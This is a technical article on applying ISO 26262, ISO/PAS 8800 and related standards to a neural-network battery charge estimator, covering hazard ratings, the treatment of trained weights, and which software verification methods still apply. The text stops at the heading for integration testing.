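# Safety assurance of learned components in automotive control under ISO 26262, and what qualifying a code generator covers

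## Learned components in vehicle control and the standards that apply to them

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, the part of vehicle safety that depends on electrical and electronic systems behaving correctly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted it from IEC 61508, a general safety standard for such systems, and it applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. Its software requirements suit software that people write down as requirements, then as a design, then as code. Carmakers and suppliers now also use neural networks and other models fitted to data in functions such as battery management and engine control. Nobody writes down how these models behave, so their safety has to be shown in another way. One argument for their safety relies on the tool that turned the model into code.

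### What a learned component is

A learned component is a software component whose behaviour comes mainly from parameters fitted to data. Its learned function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that those parameters produce. In vehicle control, these components are often small and run many times a second alongside ordinary control code.

Battery charge estimation is a good case because no sensor measures the quantity. State of charge is the share of a cell's capacity still available, and the battery controller has to infer it. The textbook method, coulomb counting, starts from a moment when the charge was known and adds up the current since then:

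$$SOC(t) = SOC(t_0) + \frac{1}{Q}\int_{t_0}^{t} I(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Here *I* is the current into the cell and *Q* is the cell's capacity. Errors in the measured current also add up. A current sensor that reads half an ampere too high makes the estimate for a 100 ampere-hour cell wrong by 5 percentage points after ten hours. Engineers correct this drift using the cell's voltage, which rises with charge but also changes with temperature, load and age. A network can fit this relationship from measurements, so an engineer doesn't have to choose an equation for it.

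Virtual sensors estimate other quantities in the same way. The temperature of an electric motor's rotor is hard to measure because the rotor spins, so software can estimate it from currents, speed and coolant temperature. In engine control, a learned model may choose settings as well as estimate a quantity. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, includes among its examples an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance.

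The running example from here on is a small network that estimates the state of charge of one lithium-ion cell. All its numbers are invented. It has three inputs (the cell's voltage, current and temperature), two hidden layers of 16 units each, and one output, the estimated charge in per cent:

$$h_1 = \max(0, W_1x + b_1), \quad h_2 = \max(0, W_2h_1 + b_2), \quad s = w_3 \cdot h_2 + b_3$$

That makes 353 parameters. The battery controller evaluates the network ten times a second and uses the result to decide, among other things, when to stop charging. If the estimate is too low and nothing else intervenes, charging can continue past full, and an overcharged lithium-ion cell can overheat and catch fire. Note that nothing in this arithmetic keeps *s* between 0 and 100. (A production estimator would probably also take in some recent history. Three inputs keep the example small enough to follow.)

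In a C implementation of coulomb counting, a reviewer can point to the line that computes the integral and to the requirement behind it. The C code for the network is a few loops that multiply, add and replace negative numbers with zero. Those loops would look the same if the network estimated charge badly, or if someone had trained it to estimate rotor temperature. The 353 numbers in the network make it a charge estimator, and no single one of them corresponds to a requirement.

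A learned component also differs from code that an AI system wrote. When an engineer has a coding assistant write the coulomb-counting routine, the result is still programmed software, which people can read, review and test against its requirements, and the assistant is not installed in the vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI that affects the vehicle's behaviour. ISO states in its summary that the document gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods.

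### From data to vehicle

The example network reaches the car by this route:

1. Data: engineers charge and discharge cells in a laboratory, logging voltage, current and temperature next to a reference value for the charge.
2. Training framework: software such as PyTorch or TensorFlow adjusts the 353 parameters until the network's outputs lie close to the reference values.
3. Exported model: the framework writes the network's structure and parameters to a file, for instance in the exchange format ONNX.
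4. Code generator: this tool turns the file into source code, usually C. At this step or the one before, engineers may apply quantisation, which replaces the network's numbers with lower-precision ones so that it runs faster or in less memory.
5. Compiler: a second tool turns the C into machine code for the target processor.
6. Processor: the chip in the battery controller runs the machine code on live sensor readings.

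The argument under examination comes in at the fourth step. Tool qualification under ISO 26262 means assembling evidence that a tool can be trusted for a stated use. A separate rating, the tool confidence level, determines whether a tool needs qualification. The argument is that engineers can trust the code because a qualified tool generated it, and that the learned component therefore has the assurance it needs.

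Control engineers have long drawn their designs as block diagrams and used a generator to produce the C code. A trustworthy generator provides much of the assurance in that case, because people drew and reviewed the diagram. With a neural network, the generator's input is instead a file produced by the first three steps.

### The parts of ISO 26262 that matter here

Work under ISO 26262 starts with the item, which is a vehicle-level function together with its electrical and electronic systems. In the running example, the item is battery management, including the sensors, the controller and the switches that disconnect the battery. The network is one element of this item.

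Hazard analysis comes next. In Part 3 of the standard, ISO (2018) sets out the steps in order: analyse the driving situations and identify hazards, classify the hazardous events, then determine the safety goals. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, uses headlights to explain the terms. Headlights going out unintentionally is a hazard, and it becomes a hazardous event when combined with a situation, such as driving in the dark on a winding country road. The item's design and construction do not affect the analysis at this stage, so putting a neural network into the battery controller does not change the rating of an overcharge, which depends on what the overcharge does to people.

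Analysts rate each hazardous event on three scales, described in Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, the probability of being in the situation, runs from E0 to E4. Controllability, from C0 to C3, covers what the driver can do about the hazard, excluding anything the vehicle's own electronics do. A table in Part 3 of ISO 26262 combines the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. S3, E4 and C3 together give ASIL D, the most demanding. Each step down on any scale lowers the result by one level, so S3 with E4 and C2 gives ASIL C, and S3 with E2 and C2 gives ASIL A. The level below ASIL A is QM, for quality management, where ordinary good development practice is enough. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) notes in Part 1, its vocabulary, that QM is not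 an ASIL.

By ISO's definition, the ASIL specifies which of the standard's requirements and safety measures a developer must apply to avoid unreasonable risk. It is assigned to a safety goal, the top-level safety requirement that comes out of the hazard analysis, and the requirements that engineers derive from that goal inherit it. In the battery example, a safety goal might be to prevent the battery from charging past the point where it can catch fire. The standard covers fire, smoke, toxicity and similar hazards only when malfunctioning electronics directly cause them, so it covers a fire that starts because a faulty controller overcharged a cell, but not one that starts because a crash crushed the cell.

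From the safety goals onward, the reference process is V-shaped. Engineers work down the left side from system requirements to software and hardware requirements, then to the architecture and individual units. They build the units at the bottom and work up the right side, checking each level of integration against the matching level on the left. This process relies on written specifications at each level that are definite enough to check against.

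Part 4 of ISO 26262 covers the system level, where the technical safety concept allocates safety requirements to hardware and software, and where engineers later integrate and validate the complete system. Engineers would decide at this level whether to place a voltage cut-off beside a neural network.

Part 6 covers software and has its own V, for which ISO lists these phases: software safety requirements, architectural design, unit design and implementation, unit verification, integration and verification, and testing of the embedded software. Part 6 is the hardest part to apply to the network, because the network's 353 numbers are not easy to specify as units, unlike the loops in its C code.

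Part 8 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* covers supporting processes, including configuration management, change management, the qualification of software components and "confidence in the use of software tools". The argument from the qualified generator is based on this part.

Part 9 covers how developers may divide an ASIL between elements, mainly through ASIL decomposition, and the analyses that support such a division. Under ISO's definition of decomposition, developers assign redundant safety requirements to sufficiently independent elements that serve the same safety goal, and each requirement can then carry a lower ASIL. For example, a charge estimator and a separate cut-off might share the overcharge goal. If both take their voltage reading from the same sensor, one faulty sensor makes both fail, which is why Part 9 also covers the analysis of dependent failures. It also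 gives criteria for the coexistence of elements, which matter when software with different ASILs shares a processor.

The scopes of Parts 4 to 9 of ISO 26262 all exclude nominal performance, though the wording varies. ISO states for Part 6 that the document does not address the nominal performance of electrical and electronic systems, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has gone wrong with it. Nominal performance is rarely a safety question for a brake light, but it is almost the whole safety question for a network that estimates battery charge. The network's estimate can be several percentage points off on a cold morning even when all the hardware and code are working as designed.

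### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), usually shortened to SOTIF, addresses harm of that kind. It covers unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are shortfalls in a system's specification or performance that can cause harm even though nothing has broken. A camera that misses a pedestrian against a low sun is a typical case. Engineers following the standard look for the conditions that trigger such shortfalls, modify the function to deal with them, and evaluate the remaining risk in known and unknown scenarios. ISO wrote it mainly for functions that need situational awareness, such as emergency braking and automated driving, where complex sensors and algorithms build a picture of the surroundings. Faults fall under ISO 26262 instead. A charge estimator does not need situational awareness, so the idea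 of a functional insufficiency applies to it more readily than the standard itself does.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers such components. (PAS stands for publicly available specification, a type of ISO publication that needs less consensus than a full International Standard.) ISO describes it as tailoring or extending ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and extending ISO 21448 for their functional insufficiencies. ISO gives the AI-based engine control unit as an example of a system to which ISO/PAS 8800 applies but ISO 21448 does not. A draft that ISO circulated in August 2024 named Parts 4, 6 and 8 as the parts of ISO 26262 it drew on. The specification adds a lifecycle for datasets, a causal model of AI errors, methods for deriving safety requirements for learned components, and measures for the period after the vehicle is on the road. It also has a clause on confidence in AI development frameworks,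 which correspond to the second step on the route above, and an annex on the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. Hazard analysis is still covered by the older standards. The specification sets no numerical targets, because ISO says that AI applications vary too much, and the state of the art moves too fast, for detailed requirements. It concentrates instead on principles for building an assurance argument specific to each project, which leaves many decisions to the developer and the assessor.

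### Editions in force and drafts in progress

The second edition of ISO 26262 is in force. ISO published Part 1 on 17 December 2018, and in 2024 it confirmed Part 6 but marked it for revision. ISO's list of the main changes from the 2011 edition includes guidance on model-based development and on software tools, but nothing on machine learning.

A third edition of ISO 26262 is being prepared. According to the Serbian standards institute's record for the revised Part 8, a 12-week ballot on the draft international standard began on 14 October 2026, so it would close on 6 January 2027. The drafts of Part 5, on hardware, and Part 10, the guideline to the series, went to ballot on the same day. National bodies vote and comment on the drafts in these ballots, so the text can still change.

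Forecasts differ on when the third edition of ISO 26262 will be published. In *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (January 2024), the testing company UL expected it no earlier than 2027, with a Part 6 tailored to machine learning. The consultancy Omnex, in its July 2026 *Automotive Standards Update*, forecast the second quarter of 2028. Omnex also placed the draft international standard in late 2027, a year after the ballots actually began, so its publication date may be too late as well. However, Part 6, which covers software, could easily take longer than the other parts. Omnex reported around 300 comments on it, more than on any other part, and listed the validation of machine learning among the gaps still to fill.

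A multi-part International Standard, ISO 8800, is due to replace ISO/PAS 8800, which dates from December 2024. ISO registered two of its parts as new projects on 7 October 2026. Part 1 of ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* will contain the definitions and concepts. ISO describes Part 2 as the general requirements, independent of any particular AI technology, on which later parts for specific methods such as machine learning can build. Both parts are at an early stage, and no requirements exist yet. A technical report, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, may be useful sooner. DIN, the German standards institute, lists 2 June 2026 as the start of work on it. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is also under revision, and study of a working draft started on 3 July 2026.

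The 2018 edition applies to a battery controller whose development starts today, and it may still apply to that product after the third edition appears. The scope in ISO's draft record for Part 8 exempts systems already under development on the publication date, but specifies a tailored safety lifecycle for later alterations to them. Retraining the network on new cell data would plausibly count as an alteration.

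## Deciding which rules govern the component

An assessor has to know which rules apply to the battery network before judging any evidence about it. The rules depend on what harm a wrong estimate can do to people, where the network ends and ordinary software begins, how well existing methods suit the technology, and what the trained parameters count as under ISO 26262. Engineers do best to settle these questions in that order, because the answer to the first can make most of the others unnecessary.

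### Whether a safety requirement reaches the network

A safety goal applies to the whole item. Under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), engineers assign the goal's requirements to individual elements in the functional safety concept, after the hazard analysis. Until they do, they cannot tell whether the learned component has a safety requirement.

In the running example, the controller stops charging when the estimated charge reaches a limit, so an underestimate leads to overcharging. Assume the hazard is rated S3 because a battery fire can kill, E4 because owners charge their cars most days, and C2 because people near the car will usually notice smoke or a warning in time to get away. These ratings give ASIL C. An assessor should challenge the C2 rating because many cars charge overnight in a garage under a bedroom. A C3 rating would give ASIL D.

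In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) at the Swedish research institute RISE studied a learned estimator of battery charge. They too treated underestimating the charge as the dangerous error, and linked it to battery gas entering the passenger compartment, the most severe hazard in their case.

The illustrative requirement is that the estimate never understates the true charge by more than 5 percentage points:

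$$s \ge SOC - 5$$

It inherits ASIL C. The 5 points come from the charging limit. If the controller stops charging at an estimated 95 per cent (also an invented figure) and the estimate is 5 points low, the cell is actually at 100 per cent. With a limit of 90 per cent, the network's estimate could be 10 points low. Engineers can therefore tolerate a less accurate estimate by giving up battery capacity.

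The requirement does not limit how far the estimate can exceed the true value. An estimate that is too high ends charging early, which is merely inconvenient, but on the road it can leave the driver with an empty battery in the fast lane. That is a separate hazard, which needs its own rating and perhaps its own requirement.

How much of a safety goal is assigned to a learned component depends on the rest of the vehicle and can change between versions. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues describe a classifier that uses microphones in the wheel housings to tell whether the road is dry. In earlier versions, the vehicle function that used the classifier's result had built-in limits on how it could respond, and the classifier received only QM requirements. The team, from Fraunhofer and Porsche, then looked at loosening those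 limits to get more benefit from the classifier. This led to an ASIL B requirement that the classifier never report a dry road when the road is not dry. The opposite error only makes the chassis control more cautious. The tests from the QM version did not fully match the new objectives, so the team had to add tests and documentation. A project that relies on a QM rating should record which limits elsewhere in the vehicle the rating depends on.

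In the rest of the example, nothing else limits the network, so it must meet the full ASIL C requirement. A separate voltage cut-off could take over part of that requirement through ASIL decomposition.

### What remains to show if no requirement reaches it

If the network instead only fed the range display, it would have a QM rating but would still share a processor with the charging control. The engineers would have to show freedom from interference, which means that a failure in the network cannot spread to another element and make it violate a safety requirement. The engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA (2025) lists the separation of functions with different ASILs among the key principles of ISO 26262.

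Software can interfere with other software in three ways. It can overwrite another function's memory, which a memory protection unit in the processor can prevent. It can use up processor time that another function needs, which a watchdog timer can catch. It can also pass on wrong or late data. The evidence about memory and timing does not cover accuracy, so a network that runs on time and within its own memory passes even if its outputs are wrong.

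Data exchange needs more care. If someone later adds a routine that uses the displayed charge to decide how much braking energy the battery can absorb, the network takes on a safety-related role that nobody has analysed. A useful check is whether any function with a safety requirement would behave worse if the network returned the worst possible number.

A QM rating can also hide a functional insufficiency. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) considers a hands-off driving feature where the driver remains responsible for the car. It rates unintended activation of the feature QM under ISO 26262. Its analysis under ISO 21448 gives the hazard severity S2 and controllability C2, which is enough to require an assessment of the remaining risk. The results can differ partly because the ASIL table also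 includes exposure and gives S2 with C2 a QM rating only at E2 or below, while the first screening under ISO 21448 considers only severity and controllability.

Their example comes from perception, where ISO 21448 applies. For a network that estimates battery charge, analysts can take the same precaution by rating an understated charge in the hazard analysis, whatever its cause, including a network that is simply inaccurate.

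### Dividing the controller between the standards

The example network has a safety requirement, so the engineers now decide which standard covers which part of the controller. In ISO/PAS 8800, an AI system contains one or more AI components. An AI component can be an AI model, such as a trained network with its weights, or a pre-processing or post-processing step. According to Skoglund and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI model and the AI system as a whole, while ISO 26262 still covers the item, its other elements and any conventional processing, even when that processing is inside the AI system.

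In the battery controller, ISO 26262 therefore covers the sensors, the code that scales their readings to the network's input range, and the code that clips the output to between 0 and 100 per cent. The tailored process of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network.

Scaling blurs the boundary between the code and the network. It takes a line or two of arithmetic, but its constants are often the lowest and highest values in the training data. If engineers retrain the network on new cells and keep the old constants, the code and the network can each pass review and the estimate will still be wrong. The constants need the same version control as the weights, and an integration test should run the scaling code and the network together.

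The battery network, like the engine control unit in ISO's example, comes under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448 because it does not depend on situational awareness. Skoglund and colleagues used only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 for their charge estimator. The tyre-noise classifier is harder to place because it senses the surroundings, and Burton and colleagues adapted principles from the forerunner of ISO 21448. Even where ISO 21448 does not apply, developers have to deal with functional insufficiencies under ISO/PAS 8800.

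ISO/PAS 8800 also covers only AI in the vehicle. According to ISO, it does not cover the development of AI that a carmaker runs on a server to estimate cell ageing from fleet data, although developers can use the document as a reference where their own field has no guidance.

Requirements can also pass back across the boundary. Suppose laboratory data show that the network cannot stay within 5 points at temperatures below −10 °C. Engineers could forbid charging at those temperatures or add a second estimation method, and either change would reopen the system design under ISO 26262. Skoglund and colleagues describe this kind of feedback as part of the lifecycle, for cases where suitable data are hard to find or the model does not generalise well enough.

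### Classes and usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

How much new evidence a learned component needs depends on the technology and on its role. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety for all industries, contains a scheme for sorting this out. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical adoption of it. One axis of the scheme is the usage level:

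| Usage level | Role of the AI | Battery example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in a safety-relevant system and can make automated decisions | The estimate determines when charging stops |
| A2 | Works in a safety-relevant system but makes no automated decisions | A network flags a suspect current sensor |
| B1, B2 | Helps during development only; the resulting function can (B1) or cannot (B2) make automated decisions | An AI tool helps engineers to write the charging logic (B1) |
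| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A network plans gentler charging, so a separate cut-off acts less often |
| D | Has no effect on the safety function, because of segregation | A range-display network runs in its own protected partition |

The other axis is the technology class. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology entirely under existing functional safety standards. Those standards cover only part of Class II technology, but developers can identify further requirements and methods for the rest. For Class III technology, no known set of properties and methods would reduce the risk enough.

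The battery network is at usage level A1. A component's technology elements can belong to different classes. The loops that multiply and add are Class I, since reviewers can check them like any other code. The trained model is more likely to be Class II or III, and Class II seems right here because the network has only three inputs, and engineers can analyse it, test it against measured cells and run a monitor alongside it. At A1 with Class II, developers keep the existing risk-reduction concepts and add verification methods. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts this general framework to road vehicles but does not use the class labels.

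The Bureau of Indian Standards text says that existing functional safety concepts can handle, for example, the software that translates a model into executable code. A qualified generator gives confidence in that translation, but the trained model remains in Class II.

The scheme also assumes, at every usage level except D, that learning ends during development. A battery network that kept adjusting its weights in the car as the cell aged would fall outside it.

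If the whole component is Class I, ISO 26262 is sufficient, as ISO confirms in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800. A component whose parameters were fitted by an algorithm can still be Class I if engineers can analyse and verify the parameters afterwards, or extract a relationship from them that becomes ordinary engineering knowledge. For example, if fitting produced a straight line from the voltage of a rested cell to its charge, over a narrow range, a battery engineer could compare its slope with what is known about the cell's chemistry, and the line could be Class I. TR 5469 contrasts this with parameters too complex for anyone to understand, analyse and verify, which it describes as often the case for neural networks. Because TR 5469 says "often" rather than "always", a developer could argue that a very small network is Class I. The developer would have to explain what the fitted parameters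 mean, which nobody can do for the 353 in the example.

A successor to TR 5469, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is in preparation. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German record for Part 1, that part will set requirements for use alongside the applicable functional safety standards, whereas a technical report like TR 5469 only gives information. The British standards body BSI says the new series covers all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning and general considerations on how security threats affect safety. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples, reached the end of its committee-draft comment period on 11 April 2026, almost two years after ISO/IEC registered the project. Committee drafts can still change considerably, so a project that starts now should classify its technology with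 TR 5469.

### Software, configuration data or calibration data

The last decision concerns the 353 trained parameters. Vehicle software has long contained numbers that engineers tune after writing the code, and Annex C of ISO 26262 Part 6 has rules for them. The standard distinguishes configuration data from calibration data. Configuration data control the software build, for instance by selecting the code variant for a particular engine. Calibration data are parameter values that engineers apply after the build, such as an idle speed or an engine map (a lookup table of settings over speed and load).

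The weights resemble calibration data. They are not configuration data, because they do not select code. ASAM, an industry association for measurement and calibration standards, describes calibration as running tests on a control unit, recording data and determining parameter values from the results. Training on laboratory measurements is much the same. Developers can also adapt one piece of software to different products by changing its calibration data, just as a battery supplier could use the same loops for several cell types and load different weights for each.

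The label also depends on how engineers build the code. If the generator writes the weights into the C source as constants, the compiler builds them into the program and they look like software. If it places them in a separate block of memory that a calibration tool can fill later, they look like calibration data. The estimates are the same either way, so the evidence about the learned function should also be the same.

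Classifying the weights as calibration data does not reduce the integrity they need. Under the objectives of Annex C (ISO, 2018), developers have to control changes in the software's behaviour, show that the calibration data meet their requirements with the required ASIL, and show that the software and its data are suitable for release. They also have to write a specification for the calibration data. The example network's weights would therefore carry ASIL C either way, and the hard part is writing a specification for them.

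Part 6 also requires testers to evaluate how well their tests cover the calibration ranges. The chip maker Renesas describes one way to handle configurable software: verify it over a range of admissible data, then show that each customer's data lie within that range. Whether this works for fitted parameters depends on the model. Here are four that could estimate charge from voltage, current and temperature, with invented sizes:

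| Model | Stored numbers | Effect of changing one number |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table (20 voltages × 8 temperatures × 5 currents) | 800 | Changes the estimate near one grid point |
| Cubic polynomial | 20 | Changes the estimate almost everywhere, by an amount that is easy to calculate |
| Gaussian process with 1,000 stored measurements | About 4,000 | Usually changes the estimate near one measurement |
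| The example network | 353 | Changes the estimate over a region that depends on the other weights |

The lookup table is ordinary calibration data. Each entry is the charge at a stated voltage, temperature and current, so an engineer can set limits for it and compare it with a measurement. Between grid points, linear interpolation stays within the range of the surrounding entries. The polynomial has only 20 coefficients, but a cubic that fits well between 10 and 40 °C can give absurd results at −10 °C. Engineers can still specify it as calibration data because they can plot it and calculate its extremes.

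A Gaussian process makes each estimate by comparing the current inputs with stored measurements:

$$s(x) = m + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\,k(x, x_i)$$

Here *m* is a default value, the $x_i$ are the inputs of the *N* stored measurements, *k* measures how similar two sets of inputs are, and the $\alpha_i$ are fitted weights. With the usual choices of *k*, the estimate approaches *m* far from the data and the model's calculated uncertainty grows. An engineer can check the stored measurements against the laboratory log, which supports treating them as calibration data. The case is weaker than for a lookup table because the fitted weights, each of which depends on all the data, are harder to judge individually, and the settings inside *k* affect every estimate.

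A permitted range for a single weight in the network is almost meaningless. Doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, because $\max(0, 2z) = 2\max(0, z)$. A limit on one weight could therefore exclude a network that behaves identically to one it allows. The same limits would also allow networks that are useless as charge estimators. Testing every combination of just the lowest and highest permitted values of each weight would take 2³⁵³ tests, or about 10¹⁰⁶.

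Engineers can check the function instead of the numbers. With three inputs, 100 values of each make a million combinations, which a laptop can evaluate in seconds, though comparing the results with the true charge still takes measurements. Checking every combination stops being possible as the number of inputs grows. The network that Skoglund and colleagues tested uses 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature for each estimate. That makes 900 inputs, too many for any grid to cover.

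The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor guide. The Gaussian process stores more than ten times as many numbers as the network, yet it is easier to review. Treating parameters as calibration data works as long as engineers can specify each value, or at least check the whole function against a specification. Engineers cannot specify each value in even a quite small network, and as the network takes in more inputs, they can no longer check the whole function either. TR 5469 gives a related reason for caution, noting that a model without its parameters usually contains little knowledge of the application, much like a software library. Training therefore produces most of the design, unlike calibration, which normally adjusts a function that somebody has already designed.

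Annex C is still useful for identifying each set of weights, controlling changes to it and releasing it with the right software. Fault injection is also useful. ISO recommends it for embedded software at ASIL C and highly recommends it at ASIL D. ISO's example of an injected fault is a corrupted calibration parameter, so testers can corrupt stored weights in the same way. But evidence that the estimate stays within 5 points has to come from the work on the AI model under ISO/PAS 8800.

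The third edition of ISO 26262 may give more direct guidance. In January 2024 UL reported plans to extend Annex C to the configuration of machine learning and to add guidelines for handling training data. DIN's *Road vehicles* record lists the revised Part 6 as a working draft begun in October 2024, so these plans may change. A project that starts now has only the 2018 annex. If its engineers call the weights calibration data, they should justify that in the safety case and cite separate evidence for the learned function.

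## What ISO 26262 asks of software and what a trained network can supply

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts Part 6 of ISO 26262 to trained models but does not replace it, so engineers still need to know which Part 6 requirements a network can meet as written, which need changing, and which have no counterpart in a network. Researchers at the University of Waterloo reviewed Part 6 twice with this question in mind, years before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared.

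### Two early assessments of Part 6

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines the 75 software techniques in the 2011 edition of Part 6. Of these, 34 concern units, the smallest pieces of software that engineers design and test separately. The paper assumes that machine learning is used only inside units and that ordinary code connects them, and it sorts the 34 techniques into three groups. Some work unchanged, mostly black-box techniques such as testing at boundary values, which don't depend on the contents of the unit. Some need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which an engineer takes colleagues through the code. About 40 per cent, such as the rule against using a variable name more than once, do not apply because they only make sense for program code.

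That percentage describes the trained model. The battery network is both a trained model and generated C, and Salay and colleagues count generated code as programmed software. The C file can easily comply with the rule about variable names, and a good generator will also avoid recursion and uninitialised variables. A Part 6 checklist for the C file could therefore show almost no gaps, while one for the trained model would show gaps in about 40 per cent of the unit-level rows. An assessor who receives a completed checklist should ask whether it describes the C file or the trained model.

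Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard should state the purpose of each technique. The rule about variable names, for example, helps people understand the code and notice mistakes, so the standard could instead require any accepted way of making an implementation clearer. Clear variable names in the C file do very little for that purpose, because someone who understands every loop still does not know how the network estimates charge.

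The second assessment went through Part 6 requirement by requirement. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted 83 methods, apparently the earlier 75 plus eight topics for coding guidelines. They asked how many verification methods (reviews and analyses) and how many testing methods survive if engineers have no specification, or if nobody can interpret the implementation. For each ASIL *a* they calculated a score:

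$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_m C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_m R(m,a)}$$

Here *C(m)* is 1 if method *m* is still usable and 0 if it is not. *R(m,a)* is 1 if the standard recommends the method at that ASIL and 2 if it highly recommends it. The averages over the four ASILs were:

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but nobody can interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

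The battery network is closer to the lower row because engineers can specify what the estimate has to achieve but cannot interpret the network's weights. They would lose about three quarters of the verification methods and almost none of the testing methods. The 0.97 score slightly overstates the value of testing, since it measures only whether testers can use a method, and passing a test may be weaker evidence for a network than for a program.

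### Safety requirements

For coulomb counting, engineers can write a complete specification, which Salay and Czarnecki define as one that allows exactly one output for each legal input. The battery network cannot have a complete specification in terms of its three inputs, because an old cell and a new one can show the same voltage, current and temperature while holding different charges. The requirement that the estimate never understate the true charge by more than 5 points is still definite, but engineers can check it only against a cell's measured charge.

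Salay and Czarnecki proposed replacing the complete specification with two documents. One sets requirements for the data, which should cover the whole range of inputs and contain more examples where an error would be more dangerous. The other is the strongest partial specification that engineers can write, a set of conditions that every input and its output must satisfy. For the battery, a condition might be that the estimate is at least 85 per cent whenever no current flows and the cell voltage is at least 4.15 volts (invented figures). This condition leaves most of the range unconstrained, but it applies to every input that meets its criteria, including those that nobody measured. Engineers can use it to reject bad training data and to check the finished network, and the controller can check each estimate against it in the car.

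Salay and Czarnecki also wanted to require engineers to decide, before development starts, whether a programmed component can acceptably meet the safety requirement, and to program it if it can. Their example is that detecting obstacles within 10 metres can be specified precisely, while detecting pedestrians cannot. Applied strictly, this rule could exclude the battery network, because coulomb counting with a voltage correction already exists. The supplier would have to show that the programmed version is not acceptable, perhaps because its errors would force the charging limit so low that the car loses much of its range.

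ISO/PAS 8800 is more permissive here. It requires a justification that the chosen AI technology can meet the safety requirements, as quoted in Validas' *ISO/PAS 8800*, a guide from a company that qualifies software tools. A developer can satisfy this requirement without showing that the AI is necessary.

### Architecture

Part 6 changes least at the architectural level, provided the network remains one component among programmed ones. Engineers can define its interfaces, allocate memory and processor time to it, and analyse what happens when it fails. Salay and Czarnecki found that range checks and control-flow monitoring work as they do for any software. Plausibility checks work only for behaviour that the partial specification covers. Engineers can also add redundancy by using different types of model and different training data.

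For the failure analysis, Skoglund and colleagues treated their charge estimator as a sensor. Part 5 of ISO 26262 lists typical sensor failures: an out-of-range signal, an offset, a signal stuck at a plausible value, and oscillation. An engineer can work out the effect of each without knowing anything about the network's weights. In the battery example, an offset of minus 8 points leads to overcharging regardless of its cause.

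Using one network in place of several components weakens the software architecture. If a network were trained to go straight from sensor readings to a command to stop charging, for example, there would be no intermediate estimate of charge to compare with a measurement. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage this end-to-end use of machine learning. They also pointed out that the internal structure of such a network can change arbitrarily after retraining on slightly different data, so engineers cannot treat parts of it as stable components.

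### Unit design

Part 6 requires a description of each unit that is detailed enough to implement it. A competent programmer could write the coulomb counting unit from such a description. Salay and Czarnecki accept drawings of a network's layers as semi-formal notation, but a programmer could write only the loops from such a drawing. The unit could not produce a usable estimate without the weights, which come from training.

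The 2011 edition also lists ten design principles for units, such as a single entry and exit point and limited use of pointers. Salay and Czarnecki judged them inapplicable to trained models and found no generally accepted replacements, so they added several requirements, two of which are useful for the battery network.

One approach is to choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, and to justify anything less interpretable in the safety case. A supplier proposing a less interpretable model would have to explain why the 800-entry lookup table is not good enough.

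The other is to show that every input has a causal relationship with the output. Suppose the laboratory discharged every test cell at the same rate and elapsed time was one of the inputs. The network could learn to estimate the charge from elapsed time, which would work very well on the laboratory data and fail in the car.

### Unit verification

In the 2011 edition, reviewing a unit's code belonged to the design phase and unit testing was a separate phase. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) combines them as software unit verification. For a programmed unit, engineers deliver review records, analysis reports and test results. They can deliver all of these for the network's C code, which is a few loops and takes little time to review. For the weights, they have mainly test results. Solvers can prove some properties of small networks, as Salay and Czarnecki noted. Skoglund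 and colleagues later wrote that nobody can inspect such a model or use formal methods to determine whether it meets its safety requirements, which is too strong a claim for a network with 353 parameters.

The 2011 edition lists five methods for unit testing. Testers can use requirements-based tests, interface tests, fault injection and resource measurements on the battery network. Salay and Czarnecki ruled out the fifth, back-to-back testing, in which testers run a model and its code on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Back-to-back testing does apply when a generator produces the C code, because testers can compare that code with the exported network. Matching outputs show that the translation worked, but both could give the same wrong estimate.

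Failed tests are a bigger difficulty. Salay and Czarnecki read Part 6 as treating every failure on a known test case as serious, at every ASIL. Engineers can remove every known error from programmed software. But suppose one test shows that the battery network's estimate is 6 points low at −5 °C. The engineers would add similar measurements to the training data and retrain, which could change all 353 numbers and make an estimate at 30 °C worse. They would then have to repeat all the tests, and if they retrained after failures often enough, they would be fitting the network to the tests.

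A network can also pass a test for the wrong reason, so Salay and Czarnecki proposed analyzing why each test passed or failed. The network that reads the clock would pass laboratory tests this way, and engineers could detect this by changing the elapsed time while holding the other inputs fixed.

### Integration and embedded testing

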